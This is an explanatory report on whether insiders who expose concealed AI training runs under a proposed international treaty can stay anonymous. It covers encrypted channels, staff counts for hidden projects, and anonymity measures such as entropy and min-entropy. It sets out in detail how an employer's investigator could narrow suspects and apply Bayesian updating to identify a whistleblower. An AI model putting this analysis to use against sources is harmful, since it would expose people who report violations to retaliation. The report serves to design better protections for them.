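# Anonymous reports from very small teams: can insiders who expose a hidden AI project stay unidentified?

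## What an encrypted reporting channel hides and what it does not

An anonymous reporting channel lets insiders tell an authority about wrongdoing without giving their names. Such channels often use encryption, which makes a message readable only to someone with the right key. Researchers who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now propose these channels for engineers and other staff to report AI development that a company or state conceals in breach of an agreement. But a concealed project may employ very few people, and the text of a report can then reveal who wrote it, even if nobody intercepts the report.

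Suppose a company's home state has joined an agreement that limits how large an AI model anyone may train. The company puts 1,000 AI chips into a building that it leases as a cold-storage warehouse, and on 3 March it starts training a model there that will exceed the limit. Eight people know what the building holds. One of them, an engineer, uses her private phone at home to send an encrypted message to the international body that checks compliance. She gives the address, the number of chips, the start date, and the reason the start slipped by two days, which was a faulty batch of network switches. She does not sign the message, the channel gives the body no way to identify her, and nobody at the company sees the message go. The following week, inspectors arrive at the warehouse, and one of them asks a technician about the switches. That question allows the company's head of security to narrow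 the suspects from eight people to the three who had heard about the switches, without breaking any encryption.

The engineer is the source, the international body is the inspectorate, and the work in the warehouse is a hidden project. The head of security is the investigator. In this report, "investigator" always means someone who works for the accused company or state, not for the inspectorate.

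### Why an agreement would depend on insiders

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Chips process a large body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. A computing cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on the same run. Researchers measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

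Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty around this measure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level, while 1,000 would take just under twelve days.

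States would want to find undeclared clusters because a government that stops while its rival quietly carries on has given up its own program and got nothing for it. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that no state can count on knowing in detail what computing another state does, so satellites and spying are of limited use for finding such clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They say it is unclear how easily data centers with 1,000 chips could be found, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The warehouse in the example falls in the unclear range.

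Scher and colleagues rate the methods one state could use to check another. They rate satellite and aerial surveillance as very useful for the two largest sizes of cluster, somewhat useful at 1,000 chips, and not useful below that. They rate whistleblower programs as very useful at every size from 100,000 chips down to 16, because even a carefully divided state project will probably involve many people, some of whom may talk. That reasoning is plausible for a giant data center but much less obvious for a rack of 16 chips, which a few people could run, yet both get the same rating.

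Other proposals also rely on insiders. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that whistleblower programs and staff interviews are likely to be effective. They estimated that states could set up whistleblower programs in under a year, whereas many technical methods still need years of research. They added that the reporting channels should withstand intense state surveillance. The draft treaty calls people who supply evidence of violations "a key source of information" and requires the inspectorate to maintain secure and confidential channels with an option to stay anonymous. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) grouped 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research and ranked each group by priority. Whistleblowers rank first in the group meant for covert projects. Scher concludes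 that they and intelligence gathering would likely be the most effective means of detecting such projects, and that secret data centers are the hardest problem.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more guarded. They count whistleblower programs among six layers of verification and consider the programs ready to implement. But they call the programs' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A violator could restrict the work to a small group that it has vetted and monitors. No such agreement is in force, so none of these assessments comes from a trial; they are expert judgments that draw on experience in finance, arms control and other fields.

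### The message, the contact and the content

Someone can identify a source by intercepting her message, by detecting that she made contact, or by examining what she reports. The available tools protect against some of these much better than others.

Encryption protects the message in transit, so someone who copies the traffic between the engineer's phone and the inspectorate cannot read it. It does not protect the text before the phone encrypts it, and a camera behind the engineer's chair could still record the report as it is typed. Baker and colleagues point out that the standard tools were not designed for people who may be under video surveillance or whose computers may contain a backdoor (a hidden way in for someone else). They name TLS, which encrypts ordinary web traffic; VPNs, which send traffic through an intermediary; and Tor, which passes it through a chain of relays so that no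 single relay knows both ends.

Contact is harder to hide. Even if an employer cannot read a message, he may notice that one of his staff sent something to the inspectorate, or used Tor for the first time the evening before the inspectors visited. *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems with a Focus on Dining Cryptographers* (2022) says a system provides anonymity if an adversary cannot work out which of the messages leaving it belongs to a given user. It provides unobservability, a stronger property, if the adversary cannot even tell whether that user is sending anything. For someone in a team of eight, anonymity on the network may be too little, because using the network at all sets her apart from the other seven. Baker and colleagues would therefore have employees visit a building that the inspectorate controls, with their coworkers going too, so that a visit in itself reveals nothing.

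Neither encryption nor Tor hides a report's content from the inspectorate, which has to be able to read it, and a report that leaves out the warehouse's address is of little use. *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) says that, lies and errors aside, the only general strategy for anonymity is to give away less data, "since all correct personal data help to identify". The remark concerns senders and recipients on a communication network, so applying it to the text of a tip is an inference. It carries over, but what counts as personal data then depends partly on how many people know a fact. The failure of a batch of switches is not personal data about the engineer, but it becomes close to personal data once only three people know about it.

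The anonymity set is the concept that links these exposures. *A Survey on Anonymous Communication Systems with a Focus on Dining Cryptographers* defines anonymity as being not identifiable within a set of subjects, called the anonymity set. For a given message, this set contains everyone who could have sent it, and it needs at least two members to offer any anonymity. A source's anonymity set is everyone who could have made the report, given what the investigator knows.

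Suppose a million people used Tor on the evening the engineer sent her tip. If an investigator knows only that the tip came through Tor, he has a million candidates. But the tip also gave the warehouse's address, which only eight people knew, and mentioned the switches, which only three knew about. The investigator keeps only the people who fit every clue, so he has at most three candidates, however many people used Tor. If he then learns that two of the three were on a flight when the message was sent, he has identified the engineer, even though every tool she used worked as intended.

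The investigator's lists may be wrong if he doesn't know everyone who had the information. If a technician complained about the switches over lunch, more than three people could have written the report, and the investigator may accuse the wrong one. That mistake would help the source somewhat but harm the person accused.

### Anonymity toward whom

A report is anonymous if the recipient does not know the source's name, and confidential if the recipient knows the name but keeps it secret. Under the draft treaty, a source could choose either. If she gives her name, the inspectorate and the member states must protect it and may disclose it "only when strictly necessary". They violate the treaty if they disclose it without authority.

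Confidentiality lets the inspectorate ask follow-up questions and judge how the source came to know what she reports. It also helps the inspectorate arrange asylum or a reward, which it can hardly do for someone it cannot name. But the source then depends on everyone with access to her file. According to Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC whistleblower IDs misused by staff attorney*, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and runs a large whistleblower program, found that a former enforcement attorney had misused sensitive data on whistleblowers' identities. An anonymous channel removes this danger because the file contains no name.

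An encrypted channel does not remove the danger from the employer. In the engineer's case, the inspectorate has no idea who she is, but the head of security has her on a list of three because he knows things the inspectorate does not, such as who had keys to the warehouse and who was on the call about the switches. The same report therefore has a different anonymity set for each reader, and the most dangerous reader is usually the one with the smallest set. The inspectorate is also poorly placed to protect her by editing the report, because an inspector who has never worked there may think the address is sensitive and the remark about the switches is harmless.

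### How the accused learns what a report contained

All of this assumes that the investigator learns the report's content, or enough of it. He can do so in several ways, most of which don't require a spy inside the inspectorate.

The most obvious clue that an encrypted channel cannot hide is the place that inspectors visit. Under the draft treaty, a state must give access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the call for a "challenge inspection", an inspection at short notice based on credible information. The accused state therefore learns which building is under suspicion up to a day before anyone enters it. The visit alone does not prove that somebody talked, because chip sales records or a satellite image might also have led inspectors there. A question from inspectors about faulty switches would more strongly suggest an insider, because satellites cannot see them.

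Even carefully chosen questions from inspectors reveal a report's content, and documents reveal more. In 2012, the SEC was accused of exposing a source during its investigation of Pipeline Trading Systems, a trading firm. According to Compliance Week's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, an SEC lawyer showed an executive a notebook of notes on trades, calls and meetings. The executive recognized the handwriting of Peter Earle, a trader he had once supervised, and later told colleagues that Earle was the whistleblower. The SEC denied exposing its source. In a reply quoted in part in The Race to the Bottom's *The SEC and Whitleblowers*, it said that it had used the notebook deliberately and that executives' knowledge of Earle's approach to the agency was already widespread. If the SEC is right, the firm learned little from the notebook. The case still shows how content can identify a source,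 because the executive recognized Earle's handwriting even though the agency declined throughout to confirm his identity.

In an AI inspection, staff would also tell their employer what the inspectors asked. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask employees or share with them, so that a company can learn from its staff whether inspectors are pressing for trade secrets. The safeguard has a sensible purpose, but it also lets an investigator looking for the informant collect the questions and compare them with what each member of the team knew.

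A report's content can also become public. The draft treaty requires a state that acts against a dangerous project, for instance by sabotage or a military strike, to publicly identify the activities and assets it targeted. It also allows the head of the inspectorate to publish detailed information to reduce the chance of human extinction. A leak from the inspectorate's files could also reveal the report's content, and would probably include the source's own wording.

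Finally, the accused government may receive the report through official channels. A state concerned about another's compliance must notify that state, which then has five days to clarify. The notice need not quote the source, but it has to be specific enough to answer. Under the draft, the inspectorate also hands all the information it receives to the United States and China and does not "filter or withhold" any of it. Both countries sit on the council that must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. If the warehouse were in either country, a literal reading of the sharing rule would send the engineer's report, including the detail about the switches, to the government whose project she had exposed. The duty to protect a source's identity might justify holding such a report back, but the sharing rule includes no exception for it.

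## How many people would know of a hidden training run

The engineer in the warehouse had seven colleagues who also knew the secret. Nobody has published staff numbers for a secret training run, so any estimate has to start from projects that companies ran openly. One can then subtract the people a violator could do without and add the outsiders he would still need.

### What public staff lists show

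Companies that publish a paper about a new AI model usually name the people who worked on it. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors and 287 contributors in all for OpenAI's GPT-4, 222 and 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 712 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. They conclude that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. The companies do not share a definition of a core contributor, so part of the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini may only reflect how freely each company gives credit.

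The lists leave out many people who would know something. They probably omit the workers who build and maintain data centers, the employees of suppliers, and the developer's own product staff. In its paper, OpenAI thanks Microsoft's cloud division for designing and managing the infrastructure, but that division's staff do not seem to be among the 287. The lists are also too long in one respect, since they may include people who wrote test questions for the finished model but never learned where the chips were or how many there were.

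The three papers also describe open projects from 2023 and 2024, whose managers had no reason to keep their teams small. Newer lists have the same drawback, and the one in Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) is also long. The original *Gemini* paper (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) is more useful because it gives people's roles. It lists 34 leads, of whom 13 led work on text, data, infrastructure or the shared code, which any large language model needs. Others led work on images, audio, safety, tool use or the commercial product. A violator who wanted a capable model but had no plans to sell it could drop much of that work.

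He might then need very few people. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, Alex Paino, an OpenAI engineer who led machine learning for the main training stage of the later GPT-4.5, thought five to ten people could probably build GPT-4 again. The evidence was GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's quality, which OpenAI trained with a much smaller team using methods from the GPT-4.5 program. The figure covers only the training run, because those five to ten people would start with a working cluster and the results of a large research effort. A company that kept training in secret after a ban would have much the same head start, so five to ten is probably closer than 287 to the number of people needed for the run itself.

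### Who would know of which violation

The number of insiders also depends on how a company breaks the rules. It might declare a project to the inspectorate but lie about it, for instance by misreporting a model's safety test results. It might secretly use part of a cluster that inspectors already monitor, or hide a whole cluster, as in the warehouse. Baker and colleagues list the staff who would have information about each violation, and the table below arranges their list by role. "Spoofers" is their word for people who defeat technical monitoring, for example by tampering with chips or disguising what the chips are doing.

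| Role | Lie about a declared project | Secret use of a known cluster | Hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executives and officials who order or coordinate the violation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spoofers, if there is monitoring to defeat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff who manage or operate the cluster | | Yes | Yes |
| Designers and installers of the cluster | | | Yes |
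| Construction workers | | | Yes |
| Suppliers of chips, energy and equipment | | | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | | | Yes |

A hidden cluster involves the most roles, but many of the people in them know very little. The electrician who fitted the warehouse's power supply knows how much electricity the building can draw. The dealer who sold the chips knows that somebody bought 1,000 of them, but perhaps not where they went. A guard knows who comes and goes. None of them knows that a training run is under way, let alone that it will exceed the limit. Only the eight insiders do, and perhaps two or three of them know its planned size. The facts that prove a violation tend to be the least widely known, since those that many people know usually have an innocent explanation.

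Outsiders can still make a source harder to identify. A tip about the power supply could come from one of the eight or from the electrician's firm, and a head of security who checks only his own staff will miss the firm. Baker and colleagues note that two suppliers, the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud division, each have around 100,000 employees. Very few of them would have handled any one order, so a supplier's size is a poor guide to the size of the anonymity set.

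A lie about a declared project involves few roles, but hundreds of engineers may have seen the real work. They can report the lie only if they know what their employer told the inspectorate. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors let employees privately check the claims about their own work. This could also make whistleblowers much harder to identify. If only a dozen managers know what the company declared, a report that the declaration is false points to them, but if several hundred engineers have read the relevant part, the report could have come from any engineer whose work contradicts it.

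Spoofers who work on hardware would be easier to identify, because their skill is rare. One academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of groups in the United States do very good research on attacking hardware, and that these groups know each other. The academic estimated that there are 100 to 200 hardware security researchers in the United States, including graduate students. Another estimated that there are at least 200 serious ones in Europe. A hidden project might employ one or two such researchers. A report that explained how the company had tampered with its chips would then point to them or to someone who had worked closely with them.

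A violator could also try to avoid a large site by spreading a run over many small groups of chips, each below the size that a treaty requires owners to register. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers drafted the treaty, finds that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one for setup and maintenance, and the violator could never be sure it could trust all the technicians. That seems right for individual sites, but a technician who services one rack in an office basement may not know that it belongs to a training run. If he reports the rack, inspectors would still have to find its connection to the others.

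### How compartmentation shrinks each group

Compartmentation means dividing a project so that each person learns only what their task requires. Because of it, the size of a workforce is a poor guide to how many people could report the project's purpose. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including construction workers. Most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

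AI companies already divide their projects for commercial reasons. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied from its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, employees could access only the projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting". SiliconANGLE (2025) gives the model o1 as an example of a project developed this way. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the practice separated even senior staff from one another, which frustrated some teams and slowed their work together. These accounts all appear to rely on the Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. That evidence shows that a leading developer could train an important model without telling much of its own staff.

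The tents were also crude at first. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the policies told the newspaper, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. A source is harder to identify when more people share a tent. Suppose 40 people work on a hidden run. If they all share one tent, a report about a corrupted batch of training data could come from any of them. If the company splits them into eight cells of five, the same report points to five people and the few managers who work across cells. A report that combines facts from two cells points almost directly to those managers. Either way, the company has to record whom it cleared, so its head of security has a list of suspects before anyone reports anything.

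Dividing the work into small pieces also creates problems for the violator. When a training run fails, the fault may lie in the chips, the network, the data or the code, and someone has to see enough of all four to find it. Ordinary business controls can also spread knowledge. A specialist in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chipmaker would by default learn of a change to an existing chip's design, because the company's software requires approvals and staff test the chips for anomalies. A state could order the company to suspend those controls, but the staff who normally give the approvals might notice.

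### How automation changes the numbers

AI systems can now do much of the programming that once required a team. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code into another programming language. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Claude first drew up rules with Sumner, and then up to 64 copies of the model translated files in parallel. Two more copies checked each piece of new code for mistakes. Sumner spent most of the time reading their output and correcting the process when it went wrong. The job took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year.

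OpenAI's *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a similar result with an entirely new program. Three engineers, and later seven, built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. A single agent regularly worked on one task for more than six hours, often while the engineers slept.

Neither project was a training run, and both were easier to automate than one would be. Sumner had an existing program to copy and a test suite with a million checks, so the agents could find out within minutes whether their code worked. A large training run can't be checked that quickly, because some faults appear only after days of computing. Someone also has to replace broken chips.

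Scher reports that humans remain important to AI research, although the leading AI companies are working to automate the labor of their engineers and researchers, and the balance will probably shift substantially within several years. This does not establish how many people a project needs. One person steered the entire Bun rewrite, which consisted of 6,502 separate changes. The continuing need for people is therefore a good reason to think that a hidden project would have at least one insider who understands the work, but not that it would have hundreds.

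Baker and colleagues expect a hidden project to still involve leaders, staff who build and maintain data centers, and people who oversee the AI systems, even if AI does all the engineering. They also suggest that an agreement could require AI systems that do engineering to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. Someone would have to remove that training before a violation, and that person could also report it. But they might be the only person who knew about the removal, in which case a report about it would identify them at once.

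Scher thinks automation helps the inspectorate because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring researchers, but hurts it because AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people. Once AI can do most of the research, a covert project still needs chips but no longer needs experts, so an inspectorate that relies on experts' consciences loses most of its potential sources.

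Research may need the fewest people. The draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods, and Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much hardware such research has used. A limit of eight H100 chips would have allowed half of the 36 innovations studied, all of which went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher cites this result and adds that no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. Such a cluster would also fall below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

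Barnett measured hardware, not staff, so we can only infer that a laboratory with eight chips would have a tiny team, though one researcher with AI agents could plausibly run it. Such a laboratory would be limited in what it could achieve. Barnett finds that among innovations that used significant resources, the requirements double each year. Scher reports that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips to test them, and therefore probably more people.

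### Estimates for each violation

The ranges below are rough estimates from the evidence above, not counts from actual violations. The low figures are for a team with tight compartmentation and heavy use of AI agents, and the high figures are for an ordinary team with little of either.

| Violation | People who could say that a violation is under way | People who would know some related fact |
|---|---|---|
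| Lie about a declared project | 5 to 50, or up to 700 if inspectors show staff the declaration | 100 to 1,300 |
| Secret run on a known cluster | 5 to 50 | 20 to 300 |
| Hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips | 5 to 30 | 30 to 300 |
| Hidden cluster of about 100,000 chips | 50 to 500 | Several thousand |
| Banned research on eight chips | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |

The upper figures for a declared project come from Gemini's 712 core contributors and 1,254 total contributors. The range for a secret run on a known cluster starts with Paino's five to ten people and allows for the executives who ordered the run, the operators who keep it out of the logs, and any spoofers. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips may need no spoofers at its site, but it needs technicians. Its suppliers and electricians make up most of its figure in the second column.

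The figures for 100,000 chips are the least certain, because they are guesses about how many people would build and run such a site and how many of them would understand its purpose. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site of that size would be hard to hide, but inspectors could not rule one out with full confidence. Hundreds of other people there might know the secret, which would make an insider far harder to identify than the engineer in the warehouse, as long as her report contained only what those hundreds knew.

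A violator who feared informants would prefer an operation near the bottom of the table, but could not train a large model with one. By the treaty drafters' arithmetic, eight H100s would need about four years to reach the banned level of training. Anyone who wanted to pass that level within weeks would need something like the warehouse, and would have to let at least a few people know about it.

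## Measuring how well a group conceals one of its members

Suppose twelve people know about a hidden training run, and one of them reports it. The head of security is unlikely to suspect all twelve equally. One may have argued against the project for months, while another spent the whole month in hospital. Researchers who study anonymous communication have developed several measures of how well such a group hides one of its members. The measures were built for computer networks, where an attacker studies the timing and route of messages. Pfitzmann and Hansen, for instance, assume in their main definitions that the attacker learns nothing about the sender from a message's content. The formulas require only a list of suspects and a probability for each, so they should also work for a tip about an AI project, though this is again an inference.

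### Counting the suspects

The simplest measure is the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have written the report. *The Dining Cryptographers Problem* (Chaum, 1988) introduced the concept with a story about three cryptographers at a restaurant. Either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid the bill, and they want to know which without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbors tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but anyone who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three paid, but the other two cannot tell who.

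As with the warehouse report, the set depends on the observer. An outsider who has seen none of the coins has three candidates, while someone who has seen all of them can name the payer. Chaum also noted that a set of two hides a member only from outsiders, because the innocent member knows that the other one did it. If two researchers run a banned experiment on eight chips and one of them reports it, the other will know who did.

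Pfitzmann and Hansen allowed for degrees of anonymity by requiring only that the attacker "cannot sufficiently identify the subject" within the set. They write that, all else being equal, anonymity is stronger when the set is larger and when its members are more equally likely to be the subject. Simply counting the members doesn't measure how likely each one is.

Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, showed that counting possible senders can greatly overstate anonymity. They studied a mix, a relay that collects messages from many senders and forwards them in random order. A pool mix also holds some messages back each round, so an outgoing message might have arrived at any time since the mix started. If 100 new messages come in each round, each from a different sender, then after 1,000 rounds an outgoing message has about 100,000 possible senders.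 Almost all of them are extremely unlikely to have sent it, because few messages stay in the pool for long. If the mix holds back ten messages each round, it hides a sender only about as well as a group of 140 equally likely people would.

A long list of suspects in a leak investigation can likewise give the source little protection. Two hundred people may have held a badge for the warehouse at some time, but those who left before the chips arrived do almost nothing to hide the source.

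### Entropy and the effective number of suspects

In 2002 two groups independently proposed measuring anonymity with entropy, a quantity that the mathematician Claude Shannon had introduced to measure information. Let p be the probability that the investigator gives to a suspect. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up over all suspects. The term −log₂ p measures how surprised the investigator would be to learn that a particular suspect wrote the report. It is 1 bit for a suspect at 50% and 3 bits for a suspect at 12.5%. H is the average surprise, weighted by the probabilities. Serjantov and Danezis interpret it as the amount of further information an attacker needs to identify the sender with certainty. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

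If the head of security suspects all twelve people equally, the entropy H is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. If the head of security instead assigns one member a 50% probability and divides the rest equally among the other eleven, each of them gets about 4.5%. The chief suspect then contributes 0.5 × 1 bit and the others together contribute 0.5 × 4.46 bits, so H falls to 2.73 bits.

2^H converts bits into the effective anonymity set size, the number of equally likely suspects that would leave the investigator just as uncertain. For a group of 12, it is 12 when suspicion is equal and 6.6 when one member carries half of it. Serjantov and Danezis use "effective size" for H itself, so their figures are in bits and look much smaller.

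The other group, Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, divided H by the highest value it could reach with N suspects:

d = H / log₂ N

This normalized degree runs from 0, when the investigator is certain, to 1, when he suspects everyone equally. It is 0.76 for the team with one chief suspect. Díaz and colleagues wanted to judge a network's quality independently of how many people used it, and they tentatively suggested 0.8 as a minimum. A group of two suspects at 75% and 25% meets that minimum, and so does a group of ten in which three are at 25% each and the rest are far lower. A score of about 0.8 can therefore describe someone the investigator thinks is 75% likely to be the author or someone he thinks is only 25% likely to be.

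Normalizing is especially misleading for very small groups. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two equally likely suspects get the maximum score of 1. Grégoire and Hamel (2018) similarly object in *A Combinatorial Enumeration Approach For Measuring Anonymity* that normalizing makes the number of users appear irrelevant. That number may be most of what protects a source in a hidden project.

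### The most likely suspect

Tóth, Hornák and Vajda, in *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, criticized both entropy measures for describing the system rather than the person at risk. They compared two groups with the same entropy. One has 20 equally likely senders, so an attacker who guesses will be right one time in 20. The other has 101 senders, one at 50% and the other hundred at 0.5% each, so an attacker who names the most likely sender will be right half the time. They also showed that one can construct such a lopsided group for any level of entropy.

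They proposed to use the highest probability that the attacker gives to anyone. Expressed in bits, this is min-entropy:

min-entropy = −log₂(max p)

where max p is the probability of the most likely suspect. In the twelve-person team, min-entropy is 3.58 bits when suspicion is equal, the same as H. When one member carries half of the suspicion it is 1 bit, as if there were only two suspects.

In the table below, the chief suspect always carries 50% of the suspicion, and the other members share the rest equally. Only the size of the group changes. The group of 101 is Tóth and colleagues' example, and the group of 1,025 comes from *Waterfilling* (Rochet and Pereira, 2016), a paper on choosing routes through Tor.

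| Suspects | H (bits) | Effective size | Normalized degree | Min-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 2.73 | 6.6 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 101 | 4.32 | 20 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 1,025 | 6.00 | 64 | 0.60 | 1 |

As the group grows, the effective size rises and the normalized degree falls, but the chief suspect is just as exposed as before. Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish the anonymity a system gives all its users together from the anonymity of one individual. They also note that adding more people does not protect the "likely suspects".

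Tóth and colleagues also proved that H is never lower than min-entropy. No suspect's probability exceeds max p, so every suspect's surprise is at least −log₂(max p), which is the min-entropy. H is the average surprise, so it must be at least that high too. A high min-entropy therefore guarantees a high H, but a high H doesn't guarantee that the chief suspect's probability is low.

Min-entropy therefore matters more than H to a source who fears being the first person accused. If the company will dismiss whomever it suspects most, an effective size of 6.6 does not protect someone with a 50% probability of being the source. Min-entropy gives the chance that the first accusation is right, which here is one in two.

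Min-entropy does not always describe the source's own position, though. If the chief suspect is an innocent colleague with a reputation for complaining, the probability assigned to the source is only 4.5%, and min-entropy measures the colleague's danger rather than hers. She wants to know her own probability, but an inspectorate designing a reporting channel cannot know in advance which team member will use it, so it has good reason to plan for the one who would attract the most suspicion.

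A person's rank among the suspects matters as well as her probability. Díaz and colleagues objected to an older measure, which subtracts a person's probability from 1, because someone well below 50% can still stand out if everyone else is far lower. Suppose the head of security thinks one of the twelve is twice as likely to be the author as each of the others. Her probability is only 15%, and min-entropy is still fairly high at 2.7 bits. She is fairly safe if he needs strong evidence before acting, but if his superiors want a name by Friday, she is the one he is most likely to give them.

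### How new evidence adds to old suspicion

An investigator's probabilities come partly from what he believed before he saw the report. Serjantov and Danezis leave such beliefs out of their calculations but note that someone analyzing an email in Russian that arrived in Novosibirsk might consider Greek senders less likely. A head of security has much better information. He may know who raised safety concerns in meetings, who quarreled with a manager last month, and who has just resigned.

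Bayes' rule says how to combine these beliefs with new evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds that a person wrote the report are the probability that they wrote it divided by the probability that somebody else did. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a clue if that person wrote the report, divided by the probability of seeing it if somebody else did. The intervention ratio is a likelihood ratio that compares how often inspectors visit after an accusing report with how often they visit after a reassuring one.

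Suppose the report calls the training run "the winter job". The head of security searches old messages and finds that one engineer uses that phrase about half the time, while each of her eleven colleagues uses it about a tenth of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If he suspected everyone equally at first, the odds that she is the source rise from 1:11 to 5:11, or from a probability of 8% to 31%. Each colleague's probability falls to about 6%. Min-entropy drops from 3.58 bits to 1.68, as if the team had shrunk from twelve people to about three.

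The same clue would do little harm in a large group. Among 1,000 equally likely suspects, it would raise the probability that she was the source from 0.1% to 0.5%. Among three, the number who had heard about the faulty switches in the warehouse, the probability would rise from 33% to 71%.

Earlier suspicion makes the clue more damaging. If the engineer's quarrel with her manager makes her three times as likely as each colleague to be the source, her starting probability is 21%, and the phrase raises it to 58%. A starting probability of 50% would rise to 83%. A clue that proves very little by itself can therefore persuade an employer who already distrusts someone.

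An investigator can also count the same suspicion several times. Suppose the engineer raised safety concerns, her manager quarreled with her about them, and she resigned because of the quarrel. If the head of security treats these as three independent clues and gives each a ratio of 3, he will put the probability that she wrote the report at 71% before reading it. If the quarrel and the resignation followed so directly from her concerns that they add no new evidence, the figure should be 21%. An open critic who did not write the report could easily lose her job because of this mistake.

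A perfectly written report cannot remove existing suspicion. Pfitzmann and Hansen use the term "anonymity delta" for the difference between a person's anonymity before and after the attacker's observations. If the report contains nothing that points to the engineer, the delta is zero, but if the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that she was the source, that estimate stays the same. People with no history of dissent therefore have an advantage as sources, though they may also be the least likely to report.

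The engineer's probability can rise even if the investigator learns nothing about her. If six of twelve equally likely suspects turn out to have alibis, the probability for each of the other six rises from 8% to 17%. Serjantov and Danezis call a similar weakness "knowledge vulnerability". In one of their networks, an attacker who learned that any one of four senders had written to a certain recipient could conclude that a fifth sender had written to someone else. They say their entropy measure does not really deal with this problem, because H measures the present uncertainty, not how easily one more fact could end it.

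Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007) point out in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?* that new evidence can also raise entropy. Evidence reduces an attacker's uncertainty on average, across everything he might observe, but a particular finding may increase it. Suppose the member at 50% in the twelve-person team proves that he was in surgery when the report was sent. Eleven equally likely suspects remain, so H rises from 2.73 bits to 3.46. If the source is one of them, her probability has doubled from 4.5% to 9%, which puts her in more danger even though higher entropy is usually taken to mean that the group hides its author better.

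### Criticisms of entropy and the replies

The best-known criticism of entropy as a measure of anonymity is *Why I'm not an Entropist* (Syverson, 2009), by one of the inventors of Tor. Syverson argued that a security measure should reflect how hard an attacker has to work, and that entropy often doesn't. Tor had about 250,000 users at the time, which would give each of them roughly 18 bits of entropy. But an attacker who watches both where a user's traffic enters Tor and where it leaves can match the two by their timing, however many other people are online. Syverson concluded that entropy conflates the attacker's uncertainty with the effort needed to reduce it.

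The same distinction applies to a hidden project. A source may be harder to identify in a team of six who all work from the same whiteboard than in a team of twelve whose computers log every file they open, even though entropy is higher for twelve equally likely suspects than for six.

Syverson accepts that entropy suits some situations, including one that closely resembles a tip from a hidden project, where someone releases information that only a small, known group had. Uncertainty about which member released it is then clearly relevant. But the argument about effort is even stronger for such a group. Syverson considers an anonymous email network with a few hundred daily users inadequate against a state agency because the agency can investigate them all directly, and investigating twelve people is much easier.

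Guessing entropy comes closer to measuring this effort. It is the average number of tries an attacker needs if he checks the candidates from most to least likely. Rochet and Pereira based a measure on it that estimates how many Tor relays an attacker would have to take over. For the twelve-person team, it is the average number of people the head of security must examine to find the author, assuming that he recognizes her when he examines her. That number is 6.5 if he suspects everyone equally and 4 if one member carries half of the suspicion. At one examination a day, uneven suspicion saves him two and a half days on average. For an investigator with the time and authority to examine everybody, the distribution of suspicion hardly matters, and the source's safety depends on whether an examination would find anything.

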